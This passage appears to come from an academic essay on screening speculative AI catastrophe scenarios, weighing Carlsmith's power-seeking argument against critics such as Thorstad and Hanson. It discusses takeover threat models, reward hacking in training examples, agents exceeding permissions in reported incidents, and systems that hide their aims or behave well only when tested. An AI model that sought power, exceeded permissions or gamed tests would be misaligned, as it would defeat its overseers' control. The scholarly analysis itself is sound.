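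Roache is right that being speculative is not a sufficient reason to drop a concern. But Nordmann is right that the person raising the alarm must give some reason to take it seriously, because otherwise anyone could get a scenario to the top of the list by describing a big enough catastrophe. Neither of them says how to tell which speculative scenarios deserve the effort.

Later writers made smaller claims. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, which draws on the history of environmental ethics, defends speculation about computing because it brings out values and questions that people might otherwise miss. This justifies imagining a scenario but not ranking it highly. Nordmann could accept that defence, since he did not object to improbable scenarios as thought experiments, such as Descartes's demon, which philosophers take seriously without believing in it. Armin Grunwald,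 who placed Nordmann and Roache in a single debate, held that ethical judgement depends on first assessing what anyone knows about the assumed future.

### A ladder from possible to plausible

In his later essay, Nordmann arranged the relevant words as a ladder. A scenario has to pass each test before it reaches the next.

| Rung | Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | It involves no contradiction | A perpetual motion machine | A circle with corners |
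| Physically possible | It breaks no law of nature | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan | A perpetual motion machine |
| Technically possible | Humans could do it on this planet | An economy that runs on hydrogen | The mountain of gold |
| Feasible | It fits existing infrastructure, money, law and customs, and does not defeat its own purpose | Public transport by horse-drawn bus | The hydrogen economy, for as long as making hydrogen takes more energy than it yields |
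| Plausible | It is credible today, so that nobody would be terribly surprised if it happened | Solar engineering to cool the planet, if experts are right to study it | Public transport by horse-drawn bus |

Only after these tests does he think it makes sense to ask how probable something is.

The ladder is useful because it shows where an argument stops. Someone who says that nothing in physics prevents a machine from outthinking every human has reached the second rung and still has most of the argument to make. Writers about AI most often skip the next step, to "feasible", because it involves tedious practical questions such as who pays for the electricity. Nordmann admitted that people will argue about how strictly to apply the feasibility standard. A new technology may well be feasible even if a few laws have to change first.

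The top rung is weaker than the others because it relies on what would surprise people. Films have made robot uprisings easy to picture. It is harder to picture a county government slowly losing the ability to set its own budget without a vendor's software, but that would require far fewer new inventions. It is safer to rank scenarios by the reasons they could arise from present conditions than by how easily they come to mind.

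A claim about the future often contains two judgements, one about what would happen in an imagined world and one about whether that world will come about. Nordmann called this further difficulty plausibility squared, hence his essay's odd title. If the police could read minds, it is quite plausible that they would arrest people before a crime, but that doesn't show that anyone will ever read minds. Many arguments about machine rule have the same structure. A system far cleverer than us with goals opposed to ours could well take control if it existed. A reader convinced by this may conclude that takeover is plausible without having judged whether such a system will ever exist.

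Nordmann proposed removing the future from such claims, and we can do this in two ways. We can treat the imagined world purely as an alternative to ours and ask whether we would want it, and so whether we should fund research that aims at it. Or we can restate the claim as an immediate extension of what researchers already do. Take the claim that companies run by AI agents will stop obeying their shareholders. If we treat this as an alternative world, most shareholders would want to avoid it. If we treat it as an extension of the present, it becomes a testable claim that agents that already hold some company passwords might use them outside their instructions.

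He suspected that few claims about the future would survive the second treatment, and that perhaps none should. He therefore concluded that advisers don't need scenarios of the future and can instead diagnose present ills and work towards a better world. That goes too far for anyone deciding what to guard against. A town choosing the height of a flood wall needs some view of future floods, including ones higher than any on record.

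### Checking use and morals as well as engineering

Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, agreed with Nordmann that ethicists had been too trusting, but thought he checked only one kind of claim. An expectation about a new technology usually contains three: that the device will work, that people will use it as intended, and that this will be good. Lucivero and her colleagues proposed different tools for assessing each claim, and meant their method to cover warnings as well as promises.

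Their main example was a chip that would let men test their fertility at home. It counts sperm cells by measuring how each one disturbs an electric current as it swims past. According to the press release, it would be more private, more reliable and cheaper. Lucivero and colleagues recommended the following checks:

- On whether it works, ask who is making the claim, to whom, and what they stand to gain, and then go to the laboratory, where researchers discuss the problems that they leave out of press releases. The chip's own developers thought that it was not accurate enough to replace laboratory tests or to give a result from one measurement.
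- On whether people will use it as planned, write out the whole sequence of events, including how the man gets the chip and what the gynaecologist does with it, and show this to patients and doctors. They may spot an obstacle or a use that nobody intended. Farmers might use it to check a bull before buying him.
- On whether it is good, look for people who mean different things by the same word. Some patients may take "privacy" to mean that they never have to see the gynaecologist, whereas the doctor expects to give them the result in person.

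They added that claims about what a device will do are usually too speculative, while claims about morals are usually too conservative, because those who make them assume that people will judge the result by today's values. But technology changes values too. The contraceptive pill, for example, separated sex from procreation and so weakened one of the main arguments for condemning homosexuality.

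The method transfers well to warnings about AI. Suppose someone warns that within fifteen years programs will decide most planning applications and no official will be able to overrule them. A researcher would ask the people who test such programs, not the company that sells them, whether the programs could do this. Planning officers could say whether they would stop reading the files, and a lawyer could say whether an applicant could still appeal. The moral check is more uncomfortable because attitudes may change. People now tend to dislike the idea of a machine refusing them permission to build, but their grandchildren may find it stranger that a tired human once made the decision. A screen should flag the question of whether that change would make the outcome less bad or only less noticed, and leave it open.

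Lucivero and colleagues treat plausibility as relative to an audience, so a claim can be plausible to the public and absurd to engineers. They draw on more kinds of experts and more history to expose each group's assumptions. This works when the groups disagree because they know different things. In the argument over machine rule, well-informed people often know the same things and still disagree, and this method can't help them any further.

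### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar took up the same problem for AI in 2025. He wanted to defend "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to find a technology's ethical problems before they occur, while admitting that most predictions about technology are poor. He proposed looking no further ahead than the technological horizon, the limit of the possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we know now about AI and our social, political and economic structures.

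We need knowledge of both existing AI systems and existing society, because we could give a purely hypothetical system any powers we like, and we would have to invent a completely different society too. Within the horizon, Lazar asks what hazards and opportunities would arise under our present institutions if plausible extensions of today's systems gained certain abilities. He advises against trying to predict how things will turn out overall. He expects, for instance, that AI agents released into an economy dominated by a few large platforms would tend to concentrate power further, though other forces could outweigh this tendency.

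Lazar gives four conditions under which a technology especially needs this sort of attention in advance:

1. Technical progress is rapid.
2. The time between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
3. The best and worst possible outcomes are very far apart.
4. There are ways to influence the outcome beforehand.

He thinks AI clearly meets the first and third. He calls the second contentious, because many technologies took a long time to spread, but points out that a company can deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update. On the fourth, he contrasts AI with cloning, where ethicists can advise whether to proceed but can hardly adjust the clone. Developers can adjust how an AI agent behaves, and must do so in some way before releasing it.

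These conditions show where looking ahead would be useful, but not whether a particular scenario is plausible. Even an unsupported rumour that a chatbot is secretly running a central bank would meet them, because it concerns a fast-moving technology that spreads quickly, has high stakes and can be influenced.

Lazar supports his approach with the case of biased algorithms. Researchers warned early that programs trained on past decisions would discriminate against minorities. He says the harm has so far been smaller than a reader of that literature might have feared, and he credits the warnings. If he is right, a successful warning looks false afterwards, which makes it hard to judge forecasters by their record. But the harm would also look small if the fears had been exaggerated, and he offers no comparison with places that ignored the warnings. Someone making this argument should be able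 to name systems that developers changed or withdrew because of the warnings.

The hard case for him is transformative AI, by which he means AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has unprecedented capabilities that are difficult to anticipate in detail. He puts it within the horizon if we should expect it to come from systems relevantly similar to today's and to arrive in a world much the same as today's. He thinks both conditions hold, since he sees a non-trivial prospect of transformative AI within a decade, probably from the companies that now lead the field, but he allows that reasonable experts disagree.

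Lazar's argument about similarity is the weaker of the two. He expects future systems to resemble present ones about as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles GPT-2 from 2019. Those two models share a basic design, but their abilities are enormously different. Lazar recalls that as late as 2022 many people thought real command of language would require general intelligence, so they could not predict what the design would be able to do even though they knew it.

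The question about the rest of the world suits a sudden seizure of control, which would happen in a world much like ours if it happened soon. It suits only the beginning of a gradual loss of control, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that has changed firms, states and culture by the end. A ranker could accept the first few steps of that process as plausible and mark the last ones as speculative because they fall beyond the horizon.

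Lazar has one argument that applies directly to human subjugation. Citizens could lose control of their common life to a superintelligence, he says, even if it were safe and did what its makers intended, simply because they hand their problems over to it. Companies that aim to build one without working out how citizens would control it are putting democracy at risk. The argument relies on what the companies say they want, so it doesn't require a detailed prediction of what the system could do.

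### The Bareis review and its opposite verdict

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined what academic papers on existential risk from AI take for granted. On 27 September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of scholarly journals, for articles in English. They found 233 records and removed 45 duplicates. They narrowed the remaining 188 to 110 by reading the abstracts, then to 81 by reading more closely. At least two of the three researchers read each of these 81 papers, using a common coding sheet.

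Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined AI by its rivalry with humans and measured progress by games and benchmarks. A considerable share tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, often without evidence that a machine could have them. Many gave probabilities or dates. One author argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, while two others thought that a certain type of system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make the reasoning look more precise than it is.

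They were most struck that almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, data centres, politics or companies that any future AI would depend on. One of the few exceptions they noted was David Thorstad, who argued that growth in machine intelligence would run into resource limits and the laws of physics. They concluded that these futures are "wishful worries", a borrowed phrase for problems that would be nice to have instead of the real ones, and that policymakers need not give them priority.

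Lazar, by contrast, thinks transformative AI is close enough to deserve serious work now. His view conflicts with the reviewers' verdict less than it seems to, because transformative AI need not threaten anyone's existence. Like the reviewers, he complains that the theory of existential risk often ignores the society that AI would enter. He asks what someone could responsibly argue about future AI, whereas the reviewers report what 81 papers did argue, so he could reject most of those papers for the reviewers' reasons and keep his own conclusion.

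Bareis and colleagues still disagree with Lazar about when to consider dramatic scenarios. They want strong premises first, because they believe such scenarios take political attention away from present harms, while Lazar thinks that waiting may leave no time to act. The two papers also looked at different periods. Lazar, writing in April 2025, puts a lot of weight on reasoning models, which can reconsider a line of thought before answering. The first such model had appeared only about two weeks before Bareis and colleagues ran their search.

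The review shows that this literature had serious faults. Its case that the scenarios are implausible is much weaker, since poor arguments for a claim don't show that the claim is false. For example, refuting the papers that rely on machine consciousness does not refute the more careful version of the worry, because machine agency does not require consciousness. The reviewers also acknowledge that their databases missed some views, and that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. Much of the case for taking existential risk seriously has likewise appeared in books, blogs and reports that the search excluded.

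### Testing the checklist

Bareis and colleagues turned their findings into a list of questions for anyone who reads a paper about catastrophic AI. In shortened form, it asks:

- Does the argument rest on games and benchmarks, or treat machines as if they were people?
- Does it depend on consciousness or on an undefined "general" intelligence?
- Does it present the catastrophe as something that one can calculate, and does it use dramatic language?
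- Does it take account of economic, material and political conditions?
- Do its authors have a personal, financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI?

The question about economic and material conditions is the most valuable. It is close to what Nordmann calls feasibility, and readers can answer it from the text. A scenario in which a program copies itself onto ten thousand computers should explain who owns the computers and why the owners don't notice the extra charges.

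The question about interests is easy to misuse, because an interest is a reason to look for independent evidence and doesn't show whether a claim is true. AI companies gain when people think their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. A roofer who says your roof leaks also gains if you believe him, and the sensible response is to check the attic for damp. The question also has to be asked of both sides. A company that sells AI may profit from dismissing a risk that would bring regulation, and an academic who has built a career on present harms has an interest in what gets funded.

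Dramatic language is an even poorer guide to plausibility, because a calm paper can contain a bad argument and a warning as dramatic as "the dam is about to burst" is sometimes accurate.

The answer to the question about benchmarks has changed since the reviewers collected their papers. The article came out in January 2026, but its search dates from September 2024 and so missed anything written about the agents of 2025 and 2026. In 2024, a paper claiming that machines might act outside human control had to rely mostly on tests, games and theory. A paper written today could also cite agents that have exceeded their permissions on real systems. Those incidents don't show that machines will rule anyone, but they mean that the finding about weak evidence describes an older literature, and someone should rerun the search before relying on that finding.

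### A short screening procedure

The useful parts of these tests fit into one procedure, which takes perhaps an hour for each concern:

1. Write the concern as an "if" and a "then", and keep the "if" in every later version.
2. Find the highest rung of Nordmann's ladder that the "if" reaches on present evidence.
3. Restate it as the smallest possible extension of a system that exists. If that can't be done, write down which missing ability prevents it.
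4. Put the system into the actual world. Name who would install it, who would pay, who would object and who could turn it off.
5. Assume the "if" is true and look for other things that could happen instead of the "then".
6. Pass the concern, hold it, or drop it. Drop it only if it contains a contradiction, breaks a law of nature, or still has no path from the present after someone has honestly looked for one. For anything on hold, write down what observation would change the decision.

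In the forecast invented earlier, an AI system seizes a large country's power supply before 2050 and keeps it for at least a year. The seizure is fairly plausible. Computers run power grids, and in 2015 human hackers cut off electricity to parts of Ukraine, so an agent with the same skills is a modest extension of what exists. Keeping control is much less plausible. The Ukrainian operators restored power within hours by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. Anyone who defends the forecast has to explain what would stop engineers, for a whole year, from doing the same.

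It makes sense to pass a short seizure of the grid as a separate concern and set aside a long one for now. Reconsidering the long seizure would be justified if a grid could no longer run without its software, leaving nothing to switch by hand, or if, in an experiment, an agent repeatedly defeated competent people who were trying to disconnect it.

A screen can fail by passing a fantasy or by rejecting a real threat, and making one mistake rarer usually makes the other more common. Suppose a foundation screens 200 scenarios, of which four are real. A lenient screen passes all four along with 40 fantasies, while a strict one passes three along with five fantasies. If each investigation takes a researcher two weeks, the lenient screen adds 70 weeks of work on fantasies in order to catch one more real threat. That is a lot of work to catch something like a faulty shopping app, but very little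 to catch a threat that could kill thousands of people.

The mistakes also differ in how easily people discover them. Further tests will probably expose a fantasy that passes the screen, but a threat that the screen rejects gets no further tests, so nobody is looking when the evidence changes. Something like this happened with human-level AI after 2007, when a careful philosopher could reasonably treat it as a distraction given the evidence he had. Most doubtful scenarios should therefore go on hold with a set review date, which should be only months away in a field that moves as fast as AI.

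## Testing the argument that machines would take control

Machines have never seized control of a society, so nobody can use past cases to estimate how often it happens. But people can check each step of the argument that it will happen. The argument is that engineers will build capable machines that pursue goals, some of which differ from ours. Because power helps with almost any goal, the machines would seek it. People would fail to correct them in time and eventually be unable to regain control.

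The step about power depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as power and self-preservation. This step also separates the concern from ordinary accidents, because a machine trying to keep power would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

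Some writers argue that humans decide the fate of chimpanzees because we are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than us would decide ours. Carlsmith finds this short argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never ruled them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people control much of how they build AI. The longer argument is easier to check.

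### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He chose 2070 as his end date so that many readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. The argument covers systems with three properties, whether or not they are conscious. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. Their plans realistically account for the effects of gaining or losing power.

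Each percentage below is his probability that a premise is true, assuming that all the earlier ones are:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%). His main doubt is that collections of specialised programs might do the same work without any planning agent.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
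4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but left the six figures unchanged.

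Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise concerns whether a system would behave well in the circumstances it actually meets. This is a separate question from whether perfectly safe AI is hard to build, which he expects to be very difficult. Developers can influence the circumstances a system meets by limiting what it can do, monitoring it, or keeping it away from certain jobs. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the system successfully hides them.

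He warned readers not to rely on the numbers. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and using low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. More generally, the scenario seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought visions of that type usually turn out wrong. He was also concerned that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who were already worried.

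### Changing one figure at a time

The total is the product of the premises' probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Raising the third premise from 40% to 80% would raise the total from 5% to 10%, while raising the sixth from 95% to 100% would barely change it. The premises at 40% could therefore increase the total the most, but reducing any premise to zero would make the total zero.

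In his Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah filled in his own figures for the premises before looking at Carlsmith's and got a total of 3%, which he later thought should be nearer 4%. His total is similar to Carlsmith's, but people can reach similar totals for different reasons, so it helps to compare the premises one by one.

The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their final figures. The last column in this table shows what Carlsmith's original 5% would become if only that premise's figure were replaced with theirs.

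| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Result with that one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

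The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology, because they thought powerful systems were more likely to arrive and harder to make safe. But they were far more confident that people would prevent the worst damage, or at least stop it from becoming permanent. The fifth premise alone reduces the estimate by a factor of eight.

If someone decides in 2026 that progress in AI has made the first two premises in the table certain, and changes nothing else, their estimate rises only to about 10%. To go much higher, they would also have to raise the probability of a later premise, perhaps because powerful systems arrived sooner than expected and left less time to learn how to control them.

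### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this method in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, starting with an election forecast. Nate Silver had listed six things that Donald Trump needed to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of less than 2%. After Trump had done the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would do the other two, while prediction markets put his chances at 74%.

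Yudkowsky thinks the main error is failing to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. A candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than the one people pictured at the start. Similarly, if AI systems cause a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, they will have done it despite companies and governments having strong reasons to prevent it. A world where this happens is probably worse at correcting such failures than the average world, so anyone estimating the fifth premise has to picture that world rather than today's.

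People may also be reluctant to call any single step nearly certain. Ten steps at 80% each have a combined probability of only 11%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes Yudkowsky's warning that someone who refuses to give high probabilities can make anything look almost impossible.

Carlsmith accepted that both errors were possible. He added that the conclusion could be true even if one of his premises were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. His product is therefore a lower bound, and he would have raised it by a percentage point or two to allow for such cases.

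But Carlsmith replied, in the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that some events do require many things to go wrong, and that a single overall guess can hide this. As a check, he rewrote the argument with only three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, as he partly admits, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

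The superforecasters' estimates provide a better test. Their direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 1%, five times the 0.2% produced by multiplying their six separate estimates. Yudkowsky's objection predicts a gap in this direction. But the gap could also arise because Good Judgment took the median answer to each question, and the product of the six medians need not equal the median direct estimate.

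*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing separate ways an event could happen can create the reverse problem, making the event seem too likely. Someone who names ten mutually exclusive routes to machine rule and gives each a 5% chance has reached a total of 50%, possibly without a good reason for any of the ten estimates.

Another complaint, from a reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, was that 5% sounds cautious but means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, called 5% "much too low". Whether 95% is too confident depends on what one would expect before hearing any argument. People want reasons to expect survival if they regard catastrophe as the normal result of building such machines, and reasons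 to expect catastrophe if they regard it as a strange exception. Multiplying the premises' probabilities can't settle who is right. But if the product is far from their direct estimate of the risk, they have reason to look for a premise they failed to imagine properly.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the motive that the argument attributes to machines. He thinks that people who write about instrumental convergence run together three claims:

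- Goal Realization: some things, such as money and power, would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

In an influential 2012 definition, Nick Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second with the word "implying". Thorstad replies that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim requires even more, since hardly anyone who wants a salary wants to rule the world.

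Carlsmith bases the third claim on misalignment, which roughly means having goals that people didn't intend. Thorstad agrees that future systems will probably be misaligned to some degree. But a system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is also misaligned. The argument requires a system that either cares far too little about people losing power or values something else so much that it outweighs their loss.

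He then looks at the usual evidence that training can go wrong. Developers rewarded one program for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top edge when it let go, so it learned to turn the brick on end and drop it. A third learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such examples rely heavily on very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require.

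Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he described as far from the best, it refused on the grounds that its aim was to save lives.

This is the weakest part of his case. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it will do when it has passwords and a task to finish. A model can also understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. The 2026 incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions make it harder to rely on a model's stated principles, though they fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

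### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Because informal arguments had failed to persuade many sceptics, some researchers tried mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known result in 2021. In a simple example of the idea, an agent chooses between permanent shutdown and a room with two places, where it can settle in either one. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three outcomes, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, a patient agent does better by entering the room. If the room had ten places, shutdown would get the highest reward in one arrangement in eleven.

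Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this, in which the option that leaves more possibilities open is best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. They define the power that an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power should concern only the future. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In plain words, an agent has power if it is well placed to get whatever it wants.

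Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects that this sort of power is compatible with wanting to save the whales. The theorem also mainly concerns avoiding shutdown, which would explain why a machine trying to take control is hard to stop, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that agents will gather resources at other people's expense, but they give little argument for it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce the machine's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

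Thorstad also describes an easy fix, which he calls Dreamland. Designers would replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If the network is big enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. A defender could reply that a clever agent would see that counting sheep forever amounts to being switched off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but if it is right, counting states no longer predicts what agents do, and the original result is no longer convincing either.

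The defender still has an argument without counting dream states. An agent that has to file a tax return can't do so if someone switches it off halfway, so it has some reason to avoid shutdown. Thorstad would answer that this only restates Goal Realization, and that the agent may have much better reasons to let people switch it off.

His last objection is that rearranging rewards doesn't show how likely each arrangement is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training similarly makes some goals much more likely than others, and Turner's model doesn't include training.

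Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to fill that gap in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns some goal consistent with the rewards it received in training, and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that it would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the best formal answer to the objection, but it leaves open which goals training is likely to produce. Many goals may fit the training rewards equally well, and a real system may still be far more likely to learn the harmless ones.

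A better answer to Thorstad is that Carlsmith doesn't need a claim as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad's claim is about a "wide range" of agents, each seeking enough power to disempower humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that *some* deployed systems will seek power harmfully, and his fifth is that the effects will add up. If a million agents each keep a little unauthorized access, the total could be dangerous without any one of them seeking to rule. A handful of severely misaligned systems might also be enough, even if nearly all the others were well-behaved. Relying on so few bad systems makes the fourth premise easier to defend but the fifth harder, because more people and well-behaved machines would be left to stop them.

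### Speed, success and the word "autonomy"

A bad system would be more likely to take control if it could improve faster than people could react. According to the singularity hypothesis, machines that improve themselves would become vastly more intelligent at an accelerating rate. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), Thorstad argued that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so constant progress takes more and more research. He also argued that one slow step, such as building a chip factory, can slow the whole process, that physical resources are limited, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced much smaller increases in performance.

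If he is right, the fifth premise becomes less likely, because people would have more time to notice failures and respond. The other premises hardly change. Carlsmith treated very rapid progress as one of several ways correction could fail, not as an assumption. Slower progress would also not protect against Kulveit and colleagues' gradual loss of control, which depends on competition between firms and states.

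Leonard Dung made a more confident argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), concluding that humanity will permanently lose power by 2100. He claimed that AI able to disempower humanity is practically possible by then, and that competition will lead someone to build it. In his view, some of this AI will be misaligned, because making AI share its designers' goals is hard and many groups may try. Dung reasoned that misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals, and that if it is able to, it will succeed.

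The weakness of this version is that its last step looks almost true by definition. Dung builds the failure of people's efforts to stop the machines into the meaning of "able to disempower humanity", whereas Carlsmith treats those efforts as a separate premise with its own probability. But a system's ability to disempower humanity depends on its opposition, so one that could defeat the power companies and armies of 2026 might not be able to defeat those of 2060, which will have better AI of their own. Dung's step from "useful" to "will try" also goes from Thorstad's first claim to his third, skipping the second.

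In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio blamed some fears of uncontrollable AI on confusion about the word "autonomy". Engineers call a machine autonomous when it works without an operator directing each step. Human autonomy means choosing one's own goals, and people discussing the future of AI often shift from the first meaning to the second. Johnson and Verdicchio also criticized "sociotechnical blindness", their term for forgetting the people who design, install and run every AI system.

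The charge about autonomy is fair against stories in which a program develops ambitions of its own. It is much weaker against Carlsmith, whose systems only need to plan towards an objective, including one their owner gave them. An agent told to finish a report by Friday could use a colleague's password without permission, even if it hadn't chosen any goal for itself. The second complaint is more useful here, because anyone who defends the fifth premise should be able to explain why the people who own and run the dangerous system don't stop when the damage reaches billions of dollars.

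### Hanson's unlikely conditions

The economist Robin Hanson thinks owners would intervene to stop machines from taking control. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he expects many organisations to supply competing AI systems and test them closely, because they would have to pay for any damage and would be embarrassed by failures. He expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually don't threaten the rest of the world.

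Hanson and Thorstad are both optimists, but for different reasons. Thorstad argues that most people's values keep them from robbing banks. Hanson says economists attribute this restraint mainly to the threat of punishment. He adds that anyone who starts seizing other people's property by force should fear being the target of the next seizure. The difference matters because punishment works only on agents weaker than whoever enforces the law, whereas decent values could restrain a machine of any strength, if training can produce them.

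The article gives a sudden takeover "much less than one percent", in a passage that *[linkpost] "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson, 2023* reproduces. Hanson believes that it would take all of the following:

- A system finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works on a very wide range of tasks and through enormous gains.
- One project keeps this advance to itself for a long time.
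- The system becomes an agent with goals, where before it was a tool.
- Its goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners, who test and monitor it heavily, don't notice.

Some of Hanson's objections have held up poorly. He doubted that capable AI would naturally turn into agents, but companies now build and sell agents on purpose. Owners' testing also failed to prevent the unauthorised actions of 2026, although people discovered them afterwards. However, as he expected, several companies still compete with models of roughly similar ability, and no project has secretly pulled far ahead.

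Readers had found other problems in 2023. One commenter on the linkpost pointed out that the goals don't need to change, since a system could have bad goals before it becomes powerful. Another reader, Vasco Grilo, noted that the first two conditions are closely related, because a system able to improve itself would probably produce sudden progress. If so, their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as though they were independent. Hanson's estimate of "much less than one percent" therefore looks too low today, but most of his conditions must still be met before a machine could take over suddenly.

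Hanson repeated his basic complaint in an exchange published as *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. His opponent saw no reason to be more than 90% sure that AI would advance at a pace people could survive. Hanson replied that a mere logical possibility doesn't justify combining several unlikely assumptions. They disagree about who must provide the evidence, much as Carlsmith and his critics do over the 95%.

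Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, worried about machines that are neither passive tools nor full agents. In a comment on Panickssery's (2023) post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he imagined a country in a crisis ordering a program to reduce its enemy's ability to do harm. The program follows the order literally and attacks dams, airports and power plants, killing millions of people, and the enemy releases its own program. The harm doesn't depend on a machine seeking power, so someone could reject all of Carlsmith's later premises and still have good reason to fear it. A ranking should give this scenario its own row.

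### What evidence would change the estimate

The dispute over a sudden takeover is mostly about the fourth and fifth premises. Thorstad questions whether machines would want that much power, and the superforecasters and Hanson doubt that people would let them keep it. Different observations are relevant to each doubt.

To learn about an agent's motives, investigators should look at what it does once its task no longer explains its behaviour. If an agent takes a password to finish a job, that is evidence for Goal Pursuit at most. It would be much more worrying if agents regularly kept the password afterwards, hid this from their owners, or worked around an order to stop. If agents had plenty of opportunity to do these things but almost never did, the figure for the fourth premise should be lower.

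Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety if the agent can recognise a test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats it as a separate precondition of the argument that some systems can tell whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for years after deployment, until the benefits of seizing power outweighed the risk of getting caught. Long periods without trouble are therefore reassuring only if researchers can check the system's aims by some means other than watching its behaviour.

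The fifth premise depends on how people respond to failures. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure on a growing scale and that people will contain them each time. Companies might then recall products, and governments might pass laws or sign treaties. He notes that accidents held back nuclear power in some countries and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But these corrections could fail, especially if safe systems cost more to build and careful companies lose business to careless ones.

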